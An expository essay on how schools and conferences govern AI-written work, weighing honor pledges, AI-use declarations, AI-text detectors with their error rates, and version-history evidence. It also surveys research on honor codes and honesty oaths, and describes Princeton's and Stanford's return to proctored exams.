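# Honor codes and AI-text detectors as ways of governing AI-written work

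## Three ways to find out whether AI wrote a text

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that generate text from a prompt. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, schools, journals and conferences have written rules on how much of a text these models may write. To enforce the rules, an institution has to find out how a particular text was written. It can take the writer's word for it, run AI-detection software on the finished text, or examine a record of the writing process.

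Suppose an instructor allows students to use AI for grammar but not for drafting, and receives a 1,200-word essay that is fluent and noticeably better organized than the student's last one. Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) has such a rule at UG 1, one of its five assignment levels. Students may have AI correct the grammar, vocabulary, spelling and mechanics of text they have already written, but AI may not generate, rewrite or restructure anything. Students must also state in writing which tools they used and how.

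A pledge is a signed statement that the writer kept the rules. It gives the instructor the student's word, which is useful because nobody else was present for all of the writing. But a dishonest student can sign a pledge too, and an honest student can sign one in error, for example after asking a chatbot to smooth three paragraphs and believing that this counts as correcting grammar. A declaration, in which the writer states whether and how AI was used, gives the instructor more information. Yeshiva University's sample form asks for the tool, the purpose and the part of the work. A student who fills it in truthfully will report the smoothed paragraphs, whereas with only a pledge, neither the student nor the instructor would have noticed that the smoothing may have broken the rules.

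A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. The instructor pastes in an essay and gets a score that reflects how closely its wording resembles that of language models. The score doesn't take into account the student's notes, the time spent or any chatbot conversation, so two students who submit the same text get the same score, even if one wrote it and the other copied it from a chatbot.

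Provenance is evidence of a text's origin and history that does not depend on its style. For an essay, it is usually a process record such as a word processor's version history, though it can also be a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's provider builds into the model's output. A version history might show that the essay grew over four evenings, with many small corrections at the end, or that 900 words were pasted in at once shortly before the deadline. Of the three kinds of evidence, provenance bears most directly on the rule, which concerns what the student did. But a version history covers only one file. The 900 words may have come from the student's own notes in another program, and a student can retype a chatbot's answer by hand.

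Some institutions use all three. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs then ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the submissions and let some authors with high scores respond with a version history. The history had to identify a "pre-AI" checkpoint, a second checkpoint just after the heaviest AI edits, and the submitted paper. Authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

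### What makes a rule an honor code

Relying on the writer's word is much older than chatbots. An honor code is a community rule under which members pledge honesty, usually accept a duty to report violations, and work largely without supervision. In *The Evolution of Collegiate Honor Codes*, Merhar, Fash and Kuncel (2024) add a judicial process run by students, and warn that some schools call their ordinary integrity policies honor codes, which confuses the research. Yeshiva University's AI policy relies on written statements from students but has no peer reporting or student court, so it is not an honor code in this sense.

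Princeton's honor code dates from 1893. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), a memo to the faculty from two of the university's deans, describes the code and proposes changing one part of it. On each examination the student writes "I pledge my honor that I have not violated the Honor Code." Every student must report suspected violations, and a student-run Honor Committee investigates the reports and decides the cases. The faculty kept proctors out because it took the duty to report as a substitute for proctoring, the supervision of an exam by staff in the room or by software. The lack of supervision therefore depends on students being willing to report one another.

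Honor codes differ between colleges. Under William & Mary's *2026-27 Honor Code*, students sign a pledge on arrival. The university encourages them to act on suspected violations, but staying silent does not break the code. Student panels decide most cases and can find a student responsible only if the violation is proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Instructors may take reasonable precautions against cheating.

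Much of this may not carry over to essays. Princeton's Honor Committee handles only in-class examinations, while a joint committee of faculty and students handles suspected violations in papers, problem sets and take-home exams. Some codes are broader, however. Stanford Magazine's *Whose Idea Was That* quotes a version of Stanford's code that covered reports and any other graded work, and sums up the principle common to such codes as honest work "without being policed". But even where a code covers essays, no classmate is there to see a student use a chatbot at home, so peers have little to report. Homework is also normally unsupervised, with or without an honor code. The code still provides a pledge and, if someone makes an accusation, judgment by fellow students.

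### AI-written and AI-edited text

AI-written text is text whose wording comes mainly from a language model. AI-edited text is text that a person drafted and a language model then reworded or corrected. A student who changes a few sentences in a chatbot's essay still has an AI-written essay, because the chatbot drafted it.

Most rules draw the line somewhere between the two. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the STM Association, a trade body of academic publishers, distinguishes improving the language of text that people primarily wrote from drafting, which includes significant expansion or rewriting. English Wikipedia's guideline, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), bars editors from generating or rewriting articles with a language model but lets them accept basic copyedits to their own writing.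 Applicants to the University of Notre Dame may use AI to check spelling and grammar, or to brainstorm before they write, but not to draft their essays. Similarly, one of the two reviewing policies in *LLM Policy*, from ICML, another machine-learning conference, lets peer reviewers polish a review with a language model but not have it write one.

These institutions want the thinking to be the writer's own, and correcting a verb doesn't change the thinking. The NeurIPS chairs also argued that when a paper is visibly AI-written, readers cannot know whether its authors checked every line or whether the ideas are theirs, and reviewers are left to find out. Instructors have a similar problem, since a grade should measure what the student can do. A total ban would also be hard to apply because ordinary word processors now include correction tools. Yeshiva University exempts built-in spellcheck,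 grammar underlining and autocomplete of a few words at every level unless the assignment tests that skill.

Publishers disagree about whether writers must disclose AI editing. Under the STM Association's 2023 guidelines, writers don't need to disclose language refinement, but Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks authors to declare AI copy-editing. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) puts polishing the language in a green category of permitted uses and extensive copy-editing in an amber category that calls for human oversight and disclosure.

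The problem with the line is that much real use falls near it. The NeurIPS chairs classed proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permissible, and generating a passage from a one-sentence plan as clearly impermissible. They listed heavy line editing, reorganizing paragraphs, translation, and drafts that pass back and forth between a person and a model as borderline. Reorganizing paragraphs, however, is clearly a violation at Yeshiva University's UG 1 level.

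Researchers have tried to put numbers on the territory in between. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use an edit ratio. They count the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the human draft into the edited version, and divide by the length of the longer text:

edit ratio = word changes ÷ length of the longer version

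A purely human text scores 0 and a fully generated one scores 1. If a chatbot makes 240 word changes to a student's 1,200-word draft and leaves the length the same, the ratio of changed words to total words is 240 ÷ 1,200, or 0.2. Calculating this ratio requires both versions, but the instructor has only the final one unless the student kept the draft.

Even an exact ratio would not settle the case. *MixDetect* (2026), which introduces a method for locating AI edits word by word, defines the magnitude of editing as scope (how much of the text is edited) multiplied by intensity (how heavily those parts are changed). Light corrections to four fifths of the essay, at an intensity of 0.25, give 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same result as having a chatbot write the entire final fifth (0.2 × 1). The instructor's rule could well permit the first essay and certainly forbids the second.

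### Thresholds and errors in a class of 100 essays

A detector returns a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which a text is flagged. As an illustration, suppose the instructor runs a detector on 100 essays, 10 written by a chatbot and 90 by students. Assume for now that nobody used AI for editing.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 8 | 2 | 10 |
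| Human-written | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of submitted texts that are AI-written, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as AI-written, here 9 in 90, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector misses, here 2 in 10, or 20%. The chance that a flagged text is AI-written, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate as well as both error rates.

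Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At a higher setting, the same detector might flag 5 of the 10 AI-written essays and 1 of the 90 human-written ones, for a false positive rate of about 1% and a false negative rate of 50%. At a lower setting, it might flag all 10 AI-written essays and 27 of the human-written ones, for a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of zero. An instructor who most wants to avoid accusing an honest student will choose the higher setting and miss half the AI-written essays.

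The NeurIPS chairs used Pangram, which divides a paper into windows of text and flags each window that it estimates has a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. The paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged, so a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word. The chairs rejected papers that scored 90% or above, without appeal. For scores between 80% and 90%, they generally let authors submit a version history in their defence. Yeshiva University gives detectors much less weight. A flag may prompt a conversation with the student but cannot by itself support a finding of misconduct.

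AI-edited essays complicate the table. Suppose 30 of the 90 students had a chatbot correct their grammar, as the rule allows, and 6 of the 9 mistaken flags fell on their essays. All 9 flags are still mistakes under this instructor's rule. But a colleague who bans AI entirely would count 40 essays as breaking the rule, of which the detector flagged 14 and missed 26, and only 3 of the other 60 essays as wrongly flagged. With the same output, the detector now has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 65%. Anyone reading a detector's error rates therefore needs to know whether the testers counted AI-edited text as AI-written.

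### Trust and surveillance

Enforcing these rules by trust means relying on the writer's report, as pledges and declarations do. Surveillance means checking that report in ways the writer does not control, such as with detectors or proctors. The two terms describe who holds the evidence and imply neither praise nor blame.

A version history can be evidence a student offers or a record an instructor requires. Yeshiva University tells students to keep their drafts and notes because these are their best protection if a question arises, and a student can use them to support their own account. But the university also lets instructors require students to work in particular applications that preserve evidence of the writing process, and those students no longer decide what the record contains.

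Honor codes also combine trust with checks. William & Mary bases its code on a "spirit of mutual trust", but a classmate who reports what she saw is a check that the writer does not control. Traditional codes keep staff from watching students and leave that to classmates.

Declarations and detectors can also affect each other. At NeurIPS, authors who had denied using AI, or had declared nothing, faced outright rejection at a detector score of 0.5, while those who had declared some use were normally safe below 0.8. In principle this rule rewards honesty, but the policy that authors saw when they submitted did not include the cut-offs, so the rule can hardly have made that year's declarations more honest.

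## Whether honor codes and pledges reduce cheating

Students at colleges with honor codes admit to less cheating than students at other colleges. The sociologist William Bowers reported this in *Student Dishonesty and Its Control in College* (1964), and most surveys since then have found the same. It is much harder to say whether the codes cause the difference, because colleges choose whether to have a code and students choose their colleges. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether signing a promise makes people more honest when nothing else about their situation changes.

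### The size of the gap

Bowers surveyed more than 5,000 students on 99 American campuses, gave them a list of dishonest acts and asked which they had committed. Over three quarters admitted to at least one. Donald McCabe, a business professor at Rutgers University, began studying cheating around 1990 and continued for some 25 years. As McCabe (2024) recounts in *Cheating and Honor*, he took 12 of the 28 behaviors in his questionnaire from Bowers. He classified a college as having an honor code if it had two of the usual four features (a pledge, unproctored exams, student-run hearings and a duty to report) and elements of a third.

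*Academic Dishonesty* (McCabe and Treviño, 1993) reports a survey of 6,096 students at 31 colleges, 14 of which had honor codes. *Academic Integrity in Honor Code and Non-Honor Code Environments* (McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield, 1999) draws on a later survey of almost 4,300 students at 31 colleges, about half of which had codes. Both surveys asked about nine kinds of cheating, and students at colleges with codes consistently admitted to less.

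How much less students cheat at schools with honor codes depends on the behavior. Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* gives McCabe's fall 1999 results item by item, and Ruderman and Kiss's *Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University* (2006) does the same for his 2005 survey. The table shows the percentage of students who admitted to each behavior at least once.

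| Behavior | 1999, no code | 1999, code | 2005, no code | 2005, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying on a test without the other student's knowledge | 26 | 15 | – | – |
| Copying on a test with the other student's knowledge | 20 | 8 | – | – |
| Getting questions or answers from someone who had taken the test | 53 | 33 | 21 | 8 |
| Working with others on an assignment meant to be individual | 48 | 39 | 40 | 24 |
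| Receiving substantial unpermitted help on an assignment | 26 | 23 | 28 | 21 |
| Turning in work done by someone else | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| Fabricating or falsifying a bibliography | 23 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| Falsifying lab data (in 1999, lab or research data) | 22 | 28 | 21 | 11 |

Students at colleges with honor codes cheat much less on tests than students at other colleges. In 1999, 8% of them had copied from a classmate with the classmate's knowledge, compared with 20% elsewhere. The difference is generally smaller for work done at home. The behavior closest to having a chatbot draft an essay is probably receiving substantial unpermitted help. The rate of this at code colleges was only 3 percentage points lower than at other colleges in 1999 and 7 points lower in 2005, and more than a fifth of students at code colleges admitted to it in both years.

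Students at colleges with honor codes falsified data more often than other students in 1999 but about half as often in 2005. McCabe surveyed a different mix of colleges each time, so differences between the years may only reflect which colleges took part.

### How a code might change behavior

Students under an honor code want good grades as much as other students do. In the 1999 survey, 14% of students at colleges with codes rated competition for grades on their campus as low, compared with 29% elsewhere. Codes must therefore reduce cheating by some means other than easing competition, and researchers looking for an explanation have mostly studied what classmates do and think.

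*Honour codes* (Martin, 2011) describes McCabe and Treviño's 1993 paper, which set out several hypotheses, such as that students cheat less when they expect a classmate to report them. The strongest influence on cheating was how much students believed their peers cheated. Students who understood and accepted the rules also tended to see less cheating around them. Martin, who studied under Rice University's honor code in the 1960s, infers that a code persuades some students not to cheat, and that the rest become less likely to cheat because they see less of it.

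McCabe and Treviño surveyed about 1,800 students at nine state universities for *Individual and Contextual Influences on Academic Dishonesty* (1997). Students' belief that their peers would disapprove of cheating had the most influence on whether they cheated. Respondents to the 1993 survey had given similar reasons, and one wrote of peer pressure that "you would feel very embarrassed if other students saw it".

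There is weaker evidence that honor codes reduce cheating by making students afraid of being caught. In 1999, 49% of students at colleges with codes and 48% at colleges without them rated the chance of getting caught as low or very low. Most students under either system say they would be unlikely to report another student for cheating. The two groups differed more in how well they knew the rules and how seriously they took them. At colleges without codes, 43% rated student understanding of the policies as low, compared with 28% at colleges with codes. 70% of students without a code and 54% of students with one said that getting substantial unpermitted help was not serious cheating.

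Fear of the penalty may matter even if the chance of getting caught does not. McCabe was a Princeton undergraduate in the early 1960s, and years later he talked to about a hundred of his classmates about the code. Only one knew of any attempt to cheat. McCabe concluded that fear of dismissal had been a main reason why students, including himself, complied. This evidence comes from middle-aged men's recollections of a university that expelled people. The 1999 data offer only weak support, with 12% of students at code colleges rating the penalties as mild, compared with 18% elsewhere.

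The finding about peers also has a statistical weakness. Friends influence each other's cheating, and students who cheat may choose each other as friends. The 1993 analysis could not separate these effects, or rule out that cheaters overestimate how common cheating is because it excuses their own. Economists later studied self-reported honor violations at the three main US service academies, in the classes of 1959 to 2002. They tried to isolate the effect of peers and still found that cheating spreads from student to student. This supports the idea of shared norms, but because all three academies have honor codes, it doesn't show that a code creates those norms.

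### Whether the code causes the gap

The 14 code colleges in the 1993 survey were not a random sample. McCabe and Treviño began with 33 institutions that had sent people to a 1988 conference on honor systems at Princeton, and surveyed those willing to take part. A college that attends such a conference and then lets outsiders ask its students about cheating probably cares more about the subject than most, and a college with a code that nobody respects has good reason to decline.

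McCabe came to believe that codes attract students who don't cheat, while students with strong pro-cheating attitudes look for colleges without codes. A code could then lower cheating on its own campus by sending students who cheat to other colleges. That might satisfy the dean of a single college, but it would mean that the surveys overstate the benefit of having all colleges adopt codes.

Many of the best-known codes also belong to small, selective private colleges. When Martin arrived at Rice in 1965, it took in about 550 new undergraduates a year, most of them top students from their high schools, and it had charged no tuition until that year. Nearly all freshmen lived on campus, where older students could show them how seriously to take the code. Martin credits the code and the culture around it for the honesty he saw, and mentions a roommate who had cheated in high school but said he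 would rather fail than cheat at Rice. But a college like that might have had little cheating under any rules.

McCabe and his colleagues surveyed students at 21 campuses and found less cheating at those with a modified code, which keeps student involvement but drops features such as automatic expulsion. Another team asked 758 students at colleges with traditional codes, modified codes or no code about eight scenarios. Students under traditional codes judged the behavior more dishonest and were more likely to say they would report it. The team doubted that modified codes work as well as earlier research had suggested. Hall and colleagues interviewed students, faculty and staff at three state universities and concluded that a code was only a mild deterrent, and that students were more likely to cheat if they thought the campus tolerated it.

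All the surveys also depend on students admitting their own cheating. If students underreported equally everywhere, the comparison would still roughly hold, but those who have signed a pledge may be more ashamed to admit breaking it. If 40% of students at every college had collaborated on work meant to be individual, and all of them admitted it at colleges without codes but only three in five did at colleges with codes, the survey results would be 40% and 24%, which is exactly the gap found in 2005.

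Concealment seems unlikely to fully explain why students at colleges with honor codes report less cheating of their own, because they also report seeing less cheating by others. In 2005, 77% of students at these colleges said they had never seen anyone cheat on a test, compared with 58% at colleges without codes. This evidence is imperfect, because where a code requires students to report cheating they see, admitting they saw it may mean admitting they broke the code by not reporting it.

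Low response rates add to the uncertainty. At Duke, Ruderman and Kiss invited upper-class students (sophomores to seniors) to take the 2005 web survey, and 31% answered. McCabe sent a paper version to 500 students, and 81 replied.

Comparing one campus before and after it adopts an honor code avoids the differences between institutions. Duke comes close to allowing this comparison, because it introduced a new honor code, the Duke Community Standard, in fall 2003 and surveyed its students in 1995, 2000 and 2005. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of students who admitted to unauthorized collaboration fell from 45% to 29%. The share who admitted to getting test questions or answers from an earlier test-taker fell from 24% to 8%, and the share who admitted to fabricating bibliographies fell from 19% to 10%.

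Duke's progress is hard to credit to the code, however, because two of these behaviors were already falling before the code existed. Between 1995 and 2000, getting test questions dropped from 36% to 24%, and fabricating bibliographies from 29% to 19%. McCabe also found that admitted cheating declined at all types of college between 2002 and 2013. He thought that a move from paper to internet surveys might explain some of this decline, since students may worry that a website can trace them. The share of Duke students who admitted to substantial unpermitted help barely changed, from 23% in 1995 to 21% in 2000 and 22% in 2005.

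Honor codes seem more likely to reduce cheating modestly than to have no effect, since surveys repeatedly find less cheating at colleges with codes and Duke's figures moved in the expected direction. But the raw differences between campuses probably overstate the effect, and nobody has randomly assigned colleges to have a code.

### Campus culture without a code

McCabe stopped believing that honor codes could explain the differences in cheating between campuses. In a 2005 lecture at the University of Notre Dame, reported in the student newspaper (Perry 2005, *Research examines cheating*), he said he had been "a great believer" in that idea, "but I was wrong". He put more weight on what he called a school's cheating culture, meaning how common cheating is and how far students accept it. He thought this culture explained why cheating rose steadily from the first year to the last, as students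 learned what they could get away with.

A code can exist on paper without changing that culture. McCabe said that a code does no good unless the college explains its importance to students, and that students cheat more readily when they sense that the faculty don't support it. About 80% of the faculty he surveyed had seen or suspected cheating, and 57% had never reported any. Two years after Duke introduced its new code, 30% of upperclass students there said their instructors often discussed the rules on group work, compared with 45% at other colleges with codes and 38% at colleges without one.

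ProctorFree's *The Importance of an Honor Code Culture*, a blog post by a company that sells exam proctoring, describes a study in which the college with the least cheating had no honor code, while a college with a 100-year-old code had some of the most. The college without a code had built a culture with many of the same elements. The post credits the research to Ohio State University, whose press published the journal that carried McCabe and Treviño's 1993 paper, so it probably describes their survey. A vendor's summary is weak evidence of the details, but the pattern fits what McCabe said at Notre Dame.

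According to Santa Clara University's *Do Honor Codes Work*, Gary Pavela, who helped write the University of Maryland's modified honor code, believes traditional codes clearly affect cheating but that "the PR is sometimes better than the reality". Student courts may be reluctant to convict when expulsion is the only penalty. Maryland dropped automatic expulsion but kept student leadership, serious penalties and education.

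In *Cheating and Honor*, McCabe nonetheless describes himself, after some vacillation, as a strong proponent of codes and considers them among the most effective ways to reduce cheating. The two positions are compatible if a code works mainly by building a culture in which students discuss it, run its hearings and see others keep to it. A college that only has students sign a pledge would then leave out most of what might have worked.

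### What an oath does by itself

The signature line is the part of an honor code that schools, journals and conferences most often copy, because it takes almost no money or effort to add. It is also the easiest part to test, since researchers can randomly decide who signs. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest test, in which 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited through an online platform, played a tax game for real money. Players had to declare the income they earned in the game for tax, and they kept more money if they under-declared it.

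The team compared 21 oaths with a no-oath condition and had nearly 1,000 people in each condition. A group of 44 expert researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected the wordings, which included a plain baseline oath. Players took their oath before they declared anything. This design, called a megastudy, tests many interventions against one control group on the same task, so differences between the oaths cannot come from differences between experiments.

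Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. If none of them had worked, only about one would have looked significant by chance at the 5% level, so the overall result is solid. The best oath cut evasion by 8.5 points, which was nearly half. Evasion without an oath must therefore have been somewhat above 17%, which means that most players were fairly honest to begin with.

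The other 11 oaths had no detectable effect, so an institution that writes its own pledge has no guarantee that it will work, and its staff's judgment is a poor guide. According to a summary of the study for managers by Prague University of Economics and Business, neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would do best, though experts came somewhat closer. To know whether its own wording works, a university would have to test it, for instance by giving different versions to different sections of a course.

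### Signing at the top and moral reminders

Before this megastudy, the best-known advice about pledges was to have people sign a declaration of honesty before they fill in a form. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that a signature at the end comes after people have already lied. In one laboratory experiment, participants solved number puzzles for pay and reported their own scores. The share who overstated their score was 37% among those who signed at the top of the form, 79% among those who signed at the bottom and 64% among those who did not sign.

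The paper's most persuasive evidence was field data from an American car insurer. The insurer had asked customers for their current odometer readings, which they had a reason to understate because people who drive less pay less. Across 13,488 policies, customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 miles (about 10%) more than those who signed at the bottom. Government agencies began to move the signature lines on their forms to the top.

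Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all the original authors, found that signing first made no difference in any of six new experiments, reported in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. Five of the experiments, with 4,559 participants in total, varied the original design. The sixth, with 1,235 participants, closely repeated one of the original laboratory experiments, following a plan the team had registered in advance. The team also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had started with very different mileages, which random assignment should have prevented.

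In August 2021 the three psychologists and business professors who write the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The distances customers had supposedly driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and ended abruptly there, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance and a few drive very far. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the paper the next month. In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in the first laboratory experiment too.

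The failed replications concern only the position of the signature. They don't settle whether signing works better than not signing, which Zickfeld and colleagues tested. No one has been able to show that a university benefits from putting a pledge on the cover sheet instead of the last page, though doing so does no harm.

A related idea is that reminding people of morality makes them more honest. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked some students to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books from high school, then paid them for solving puzzles. Among students who scored their own puzzles and so could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer than those who had recalled books. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) organized a replication in 25 laboratories, with 5,786 participants and a single protocol.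 In the main analysis, of 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, those who had recalled the commandments reported solving 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The 25 laboratories did not retest every experiment in the 2008 article. In one that they left out, students at MIT and Yale signed a statement that the test fell under their university's honor system. This appeared to stop the cheating, even though neither university had such a system. The signed statement is closer to an academic pledge than the Ten Commandments are, but because other results in this small literature have not held up, the finding deserves little weight unless somebody repeats it on a larger scale.

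### From tax games to coursework

In the example class, where a chatbot wrote 10 of the 100 essays, a pledge that worked as well as the best oath did on taxes would cut that number by nearly half, to five or six. There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect.

A player in an online tax game can gain a little money by lying, while a student can gain a grade that affects a scholarship or a job. McCabe heard from students who said they had to cheat to keep straight A's. Players also take the oath shortly before they have a chance to lie, whereas a student may sign a pledge at the start of term and open a chatbot weeks later, or sign it on submission, when the work is already done. The players didn't know one another and wouldn't have to face each other afterwards, so the game also lacks the community on which honor codes rely.

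Players in a tax game also know what honesty requires, because they know how much they earned, but students often don't know what an AI rule requires. One of the two reasons for cheating that students most often gave McCabe was that professors had not made the rules clear, even on familiar matters such as citation and group work. An oath that strengthens the wish to be honest will not stop a student from breaking an unclear rule by mistake, but explaining the rule might. The older research does apply here, since the surveys repeatedly found less cheating where students understood the policy.

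Honor codes have sometimes worked well for unsupervised exams. Martin's quantum mechanics class at Rice had a take-home exam with a three-hour limit and no reference books allowed. One problem was so hard that no student solved it, although a trip to the library might have helped, and Martin takes this as proof that everyone kept the code. But this is a single recollection, and cheating would have taken those students an evening with advanced textbooks, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds.

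The survey figures on homework are probably the better guide to AI-written work, and they are discouraging. In 1999 most students at colleges with honor codes did not regard substantial unpermitted help as serious cheating, and nearly a quarter had received it. Those students needed another person to agree to help, and that person might tell others, whereas a student who uses a chatbot involves nobody else.

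The privacy of essay writing also matters for the peer effects that McCabe and Treviño thought most important. Students in an exam room can see whether their classmates are copying, and under a good code they see that nearly all of them are not. With essays, they have to judge from conversation and rumor. If they conclude that everyone uses a chatbot, the peer pressure that once kept them honest could lead them to cheat, even on a campus where most people are keeping their pledge.

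## Peer reporting and the return of supervised exams

Unsupervised exams depend on students who can see a violation and are willing to report it. Students who report usually have to give their own names and answer questions, because a student panel can do little with an anonymous tip. Princeton and Stanford both ended long-standing bans on proctoring in 2026, largely because students were not reporting one another.

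### What students say they would do and what they do

In a fall 1999 survey tabulated by Kansas State University, McCabe asked students what they would do if they saw someone cheat on a major test, and what they had seen and done. The table shows percentages of students.

| | Code colleges | Other colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Would report another student | 30 | 13 |
| Would report a friend | 6 | 2 |
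| Had seen cheating on a test | 36 | 56 |
| Had ever reported another student | 6 | 5 |

Students at colleges with codes were more than twice as likely as students elsewhere to say they would report someone, but about as few had actually done so. They had also seen less cheating, so it is fairer to compare only witnesses. Even if everyone who had reported a classmate had seen cheating on a test, only about one witness in six had made a report at colleges with codes, and one in eleven elsewhere. Codes may therefore make witnesses somewhat more willing to report.

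Half of the students at code colleges said they would express disapproval informally if a friend cheated, another 23% said they would ask the friend to confess, and only 16% said they would ignore it. This fits the earlier finding that classmates' disapproval restrains cheating, but a private rebuke gives an honor committee nothing to investigate.

The gap between what students said they would do and what they did was even wider at Duke in 2000, under the honor code that preceded the Duke Community Standard. The Duke Chronicle reported on a survey of 242 students. A third said they would turn in a classmate for cheating, but of the 64 who had witnessed cheating, only one had reported it.

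One reason for the gap is that survey respondents are told that someone cheated, whereas a real witness has usually seen only a glance or a hand in a pocket. *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (Princeton Alumni Weekly, 1996) describes a poll of 2,002 Princeton students in which about 62% said they would report a cheater they didn't know well, but about 92% said they would not report someone they only suspected. Some students had also become reluctant to report cheating after reading about a classmate who did so and was then questioned at the retrial in a way that made her feel she was the one on trial.

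Severe penalties also discourage witnesses from reporting. When the student newspaper polled 553 Princeton undergraduates in 1977, only 30% said without qualification that they would report a stranger, and 10% a close friend. An Honor Committee member quoted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Testing the Honor System* knew of cheating that year that went unreported because witnesses didn't want to "bear the weight of someone's being expelled from school". The committee could recommend only expulsion or a year's suspension. McCabe thought fear of dismissal had kept his own Princeton classmates honest, so the same penalty may have deterred both cheating and reporting.

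### Princeton's vote for proctors

By spring 2026, more Princeton students and faculty were asking for proctors because they thought cheating on in-class exams had become widespread. Jarrett and Gordin give several reasons for the demand. AI tools make it easier to cheat during an exam, and students can use them on small devices that classmates are unlikely to notice. Students who do notice may fear that others will shame them on social media or publish their personal details. Many reports to the Honor Committee are therefore anonymous, and officials struggle to follow them up even when the whole campus is talking about a supposed violation. Instructors had also replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones, which raised tensions over what happened in unsupervised rooms.

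The deans relied on what people had told them and gave no counts, but the student newspaper has surveyed graduating seniors about cheating. In the 2025 survey, 30% of 501 seniors admitted to cheating at least once, according to an Inside Higher Ed report republished by AACRAO, an association of university registrars. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* reports that 44.6%, or about 223 people, knew of a violation and chose not to report it, while only 0.4%, or two people, had reported one. The next year's results, in The Daily Princetonian's *Academics*, were similar: 24.8% admitted to cheating, 46.8% had not reported a violation they knew of, and fewer than 1% had reported one.

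These figures probably exaggerate how many students saw someone cheat in an exam and said nothing. A senior could have heard of a violation through gossip, and the survey's question about cheating covered assignments as well as exams. But even if only one in ten of the 223 had seen cheating in an exam room, they would outnumber those who reported it by about eleven to one.

In a student government survey of 806 undergraduates, 50.1% favored proctored exams and 44.9% opposed them (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). Many opponents said that students should behave honorably and that students and faculty should trust each other. Some critics also worried about how departments would apply the rule. Nadia Makuc, who had led the Honor Committee that year, believed most students supported proctoring because it relieved them of turning in their peers, according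 to Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*. The faculty approved the change on May 11, 2026, with one vote against, and it took effect on July 1.

The faculty needed to change very little text because the ban on proctors was its own rule and had never been in the Honor Committee's constitution. The new rule requires instructional staff to supervise in-class exams. Proctors note what they see without interfering with students during the exam, report suspected violations under their own names, and testify if the committee calls them. Students still sign the pledge, and the student-run committee still decides cases and weighs a proctor's testimony by the same standards as anyone else's.

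Jarrett and Gordin expect proctors to deter cheating, but having a named adult witness may matter just as much, judging by the Princeton University Honor Committee's earlier cases. Its *Aggregate Statistics, 2015-2019* (2020) lists 118 reports over five academic years, of which 38 went to a hearing and 24 ended in a finding of responsibility. Only two of the 20 reports of copying from another student reached a hearing, compared with all seven reports that a student had altered a graded exam before asking for a higher mark. Five of those seven ended in findings of responsibility. In the alteration cases, professors could often compare the exam with a photocopy or point to erasure marks. The reports of copying may simply have been weaker, but such reports also tend to depend on what somebody saw.

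How much a proctor can check depends on class size. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, told Inside Higher Ed that proctoring is a "medium-security" measure. In a class of 30, staff can check identity cards and watch for phones and camera glasses. With 600 students and ten minutes between classes, even checking identity cards is very difficult.

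Some Princeton alumni would have preferred to change the exams. One former engineering professor, replying to Bonette's article, recalled setting open-book exams so that secret notes gave no advantage. That worked against hidden formulas, but a chatbot can give a student the whole solution, so an open-book exam would still need some way to keep chatbots out.

### Stanford's pilot

Stanford had a similar arrangement. Students wrote its honor code in 1921 and agreed to hold one another to it, while instructors agreed not to take unusual precautions against cheating, which ruled out proctoring. Students reported two of the 136 honor code violations in the 2018-19 academic year and none of the 393 in 2020-21, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026).

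The 2018-19 figure is better evidence about peer reporting than the 2020-21 figure, because the pandemic had moved most teaching online by 2020-21 and students had few chances to see one another cheat. In 2018-19 students took exams together, yet they reported only two of the 136 cases. Neither year's count measures how much cheating there was, since both include only the violations the university learned of.

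Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer, told the newspaper that students had come to her after exams, upset that they had seen someone cheat. In a large class they often didn't know the person's name, or they were uncomfortable being a witness, so she could do nothing. Brian Conrad, a mathematics professor, said the idea that students would report one another "had been broken here for a long time".

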